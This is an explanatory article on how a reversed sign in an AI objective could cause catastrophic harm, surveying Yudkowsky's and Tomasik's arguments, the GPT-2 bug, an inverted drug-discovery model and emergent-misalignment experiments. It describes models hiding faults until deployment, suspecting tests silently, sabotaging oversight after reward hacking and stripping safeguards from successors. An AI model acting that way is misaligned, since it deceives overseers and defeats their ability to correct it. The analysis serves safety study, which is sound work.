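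A sign error rewards a system for creating suffering only if the intended objective penalizes suffering. The more fully that objective represents human values, the more precisely its reversal specifies what people would hate most.

Random errors are much less likely to have this effect. Suppose an objective adds up 20 things that people care about, each with its own plus or minus sign. If a fault set each sign at random, only one of the 1,048,576 combinations would reverse all 20. But a single minus sign in front of the whole sum also reverses all 20. Yudkowsky argues that most simple utility functions would lead an AGI to kill everyone as a side effect, and that far fewer would lead to anything worse.

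He concludes from the size of the target that developers may be able to choose an AGI design that is many changes away from a hyperexistential risk, a principle he calls "separation". They can't keep the same distance from an AGI that could destroy the world, because any AGI powerful enough to save the world is only a few changes away from one, so they have to prevent the errors that lead there.

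### Near misses

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a wider class of failures, which he calls near misses, where developers get an AGI's values almost right. In his first example, SignFlip, the AGI has a perfect description of human values but minimises those values. In his second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AGI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in the second case because the AGI isn't trying to cause any.

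His real-world example is a typing mistake. In 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, telling him to change his password. An aide asked the campaign's computer staff whether it was genuine. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have prevented this.

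In SignFlip, improving an AGI's values can make the outcome worse. If people persuaded its developers that insects matter, the reversed AGI would torment insects as well. Suppose an AGI built to oppose suffering eliminates it if the sign is right and creates the maximum possible amount if the sign is wrong, which happens with probability *p*. Expected suffering is then *p*, as a share of that maximum. If the share would be *q* under an objective that ignored suffering, then building the AGI to oppose suffering does harm on average when *p* is greater than *q*.

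Tomasik calls his version of this calculation simplistic, and nobody has a defensible estimate of *p*. He suspects that concern for suffering is still good, at least among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AGI.

Tomasik also suggests that research on AI alignment could first raise the risk of near misses and then lower it. Without such research, an AGI's goals would be unrelated to human values, and perfect research would make the two match exactly, so the risk would peak somewhere in between. This argument applies only to near misses. An AGI indifferent to human values could also cause great suffering, for instance by simulating minds in pain as part of a useful computation, and Tomasik is unsure whether that kind of AGI or a near miss would cause more.

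### Does the argument fit real systems?

The argument from reversal depends on four premises. The table gives the main reply to each, and several of these replies come from the forum discussion about catastrophic bugs quoted earlier.

| Premise | Main reply | Does the reply depend on someone looking during training? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective can identify outcomes worse than extinction | Developers can leave those outcomes out | No |
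| One sign controls the whole objective | Many training signals shape a modern model | No |
| The system stays competent after the reversal | Reversal usually stops a system from learning | No |
| Nobody stops the system in time | Its behaviour would give it away early | Yes |

The participants also guessed at the probability of a catastrophe, but none of them had evidence beyond general arguments and OpenAI's single case.

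#### One sign or many signals

One commenter compared a sign error to a bug in sorting a website's comments. If each comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, reversing the sort order puts the most disliked comment first. If the error instead makes upvotes count against a comment, every vote lowers its score, and comments with no votes come first. The commenter argued that most sign errors in a complicated system would be of the second kind and would produce something odd or useless.

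The way language models are trained supports this reply, because they learn from pre-training text, worked examples and rewards from many environments, and a reversed comparison in one grader affects only the environments that use that grader. But a single sign error can still have a large effect, as when OpenAI's bug reversed the whole score in one stage of training.

#### Whether competence survives

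Another commenter, who had made this mistake many times, said that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective usually fails to learn at all. That makes sense for a reversed grader that rewards any failure. A coding model could get the maximum reward by writing nonsense, so training would not push it to learn programming.

The reply is weaker for a model that has already learned its skills. GPT-2 could write fluently before its reward changed sign, and the KL penalty kept it fluent. Yan and Hewitt's coding models had to pass some tests and fail others to earn the inverted reward, and they learned to. A skill is most likely to survive a sign error if the system already has it and the reversed objective still requires it.

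A drug-discovery company has shown that little beyond the sign of the reward may need to change for a system to produce harmful results. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk on the misuse of AI for an arms-control conference. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company deliberately changed its software to reward toxicity rather than penalise it. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the software produced 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

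The company tested the software's designs only on a computer and made none of the molecules. Experts reversed the software's goal deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often such a change would happen by accident or go unnoticed. The software could also only propose molecules, unlike an AGI that acts on its own. But the experiment does show that a program can remain good at searching after developers reverse what it searches for.

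#### Whether anyone would notice

If a system trained with a flipped sign misbehaves while it is still weak, its developers can switch it off. Several commenters considered this the main reason not to worry about a repeat of the 2019 bug. But a person or an automatic check has to catch the problem first, and OpenAI's researchers were asleep during the 2019 training run. The bug did no lasting harm because GPT-2 could only write text. A more capable system might do more harm in the same number of hours.

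A capable system might also hide the fault by behaving well until it is in use. One counterargument is that deception is a skill that takes time to learn, so the system should misbehave for a while before it can conceal it. This argument is more convincing for a system that learns everything from scratch than for a language model, which already knows a great deal about people when it starts reinforcement learning. Tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that models can suspect they are being tested without writing that down.

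The reversed reward discourages hiding, though, because bad outputs are rewarded immediately. A model that behaved well to avoid suspicion would lose reward, and training would make that good behaviour less likely. Concealment is more plausible if the model can tell training from testing, or if the reversal happens late, after the model has acquired goals it would act to protect.

The error could also happen after release. One commenter imagined a system that keeps learning while people use it. A programmer changes the meaning of a setting in a database but forgets to update every program that reads it, and the system starts to work against its own target. Checks during training before release can't catch this mistake because the programmer hasn't made it yet.

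### Can bad behaviour spread from one task to others?

A reversed grader for one task could matter more if the model generalised what it learned to other tasks. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, provide some evidence that this can happen.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with a program and the example answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, for example, it suggested hiring someone to kill him.

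Another language model judged the answers to eight selected questions. It rated 20 percent of the trained model's answers as misaligned and none of the original model's. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 percent after the same kind of training, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code. Training with a reversed grader would probably resemble the harmful version of the experiment, because users would still be asking for working code.

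These experiments trained models to copy example answers, whereas a reversed grader supplies only a reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a closer test, which used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini. In code, health, law and car maintenance, one grader rewarded accurate responses and another rewarded inaccurate ones. The researchers then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

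Models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned on the unrelated questions. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the latest saved copy with less than 5 percent incoherent answers. The loss of coherence partly supports the reply that reversal damages competence, but the models gave many coherent bad answers before it happened.

The effect was also much weaker in the normal o3-mini than in a version with no prior safety training, which fits the argument that other training signals can counteract a bad one. But in the researchers' supervised experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference.

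Bad training does not always cause broad misalignment. When OpenAI's researchers trained models that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Mixing good examples with bad ones also reduced misalignment. According to Betley and colleagues, it appeared in OpenAI's mixed-data experiments only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. A bug that reversed only a few rewards might therefore have no broad effect, although nobody has tested this with an accidental reversal.

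Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment also spread unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would go wrong afterwards.

Developers have some ways to repair the damage, but only after someone notices the problem. Retraining on about 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment in OpenAI's insecure-code model. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity without retraining it, did less well in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training on risky financial advice had raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the model towards honesty reduced it to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the version of the method.

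These results are much milder than the outcome in the reversal argument. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers one time in five, whereas a system that minimised human values would do harm at every opportunity. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most of the training data was also artificial. The experiments make it plausible that a narrow coding mistake could have broad effects, but they don't suggest that it would make a model seek the worst possible outcome.

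### Ways to make a reversal less harmful

#### A decoy for the reversed system

Yudkowsky considers adding a term *W* to the objective *V*, so that the system maximises *U* = *V* + *W*. *W* gives an extremely low score to something people don't care about, such as a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless string on it. If the sign of *U* flips, the system fills the universe with these sheets of paper, because making them lowers *U* with fewer resources than torment would. That outcome would be about as bad as a universe full of paperclips, but no worse.

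He rejects the idea in this form because a capable AGI would realise that nobody would produce the papers if its objective did not single them out, so it would have a reason to remove *W* when it designed its successor. He suggests choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway and giving it just enough weight that the AGI makes a small effort to prevent it.

A commenter on the forum pointed out another weakness. The error might reverse the sign of *V* alone, which gives −*V* + *W*. The system would then avoid the decoy and still minimise human values.

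#### An objective that works with either sign

Another forum proposal multiplies the objective, *U*, which ranges from 0 to 1, by *X*, a harmless feature of the world that the system can easily set to 1 or −1. If the system maximises *XU* as intended, it sets *X* to 1 and makes *U* as high as possible. If an error makes it minimise *XU* instead, it sets *X* to −1 and still makes *U* as high as possible.

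The protection depends on where the error occurs. Suppose the raw score *V* ranges from −1 to 1 and the code converts it with *U* = (1 + *V*)/2. If the sign of *V* flips before the conversion, the code produces (1 − *V*)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1 but is highest when *V* is lowest. The switch then makes no difference, and the system pursues the worst outcome.

#### Leaving out the worst outcomes

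Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to give an early AGI limited tasks instead of a complete account of human values. It would avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved. Its objective would then not describe anything worse than death, so reversing the sign could not direct the system toward such an outcome. If people had to label bad outcomes for it, they could give death and everything worse the same label.

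In the earlier example with three continuations, raising the score for explicit text from −3 to −1 makes the reversed policy write much less of it. But with the correct sign, the same change makes explicit text about 55 times as common, raising it from 0.0006 to 0.03 percent of the output. If two bad options have the same label, a model that has to choose between them would also get no guidance about which is worse.

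Yudkowsky concedes that an AGI might work out the full set of human values from labels that don't distinguish between bad outcomes. Current language models learn a great deal about cruelty from their pre-training text, whatever their reward measures. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They think a simple reward for wrong answers can produce broad misalignment because the model already represents that misalignment internally. A model may therefore learn to favour some of the worst outcomes even if they are left out of its reward.

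#### Preventing the error in the first place

Tomasik suggests more ordinary precautions. Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and sanity checks or having separate teams each write the objective can catch human mistakes. Separate teams help only when they make different mistakes, and the shared error in public PPO code shows that we can't assume they will.

Commenters disagreed about how far to trust such precautions. Some thought that anyone able to build an AGI would be careful enough to catch an error as obvious as a reversed sign. Others replied that even careful organisations have serious accidents when their tests, reviews and monitoring all fail at once.
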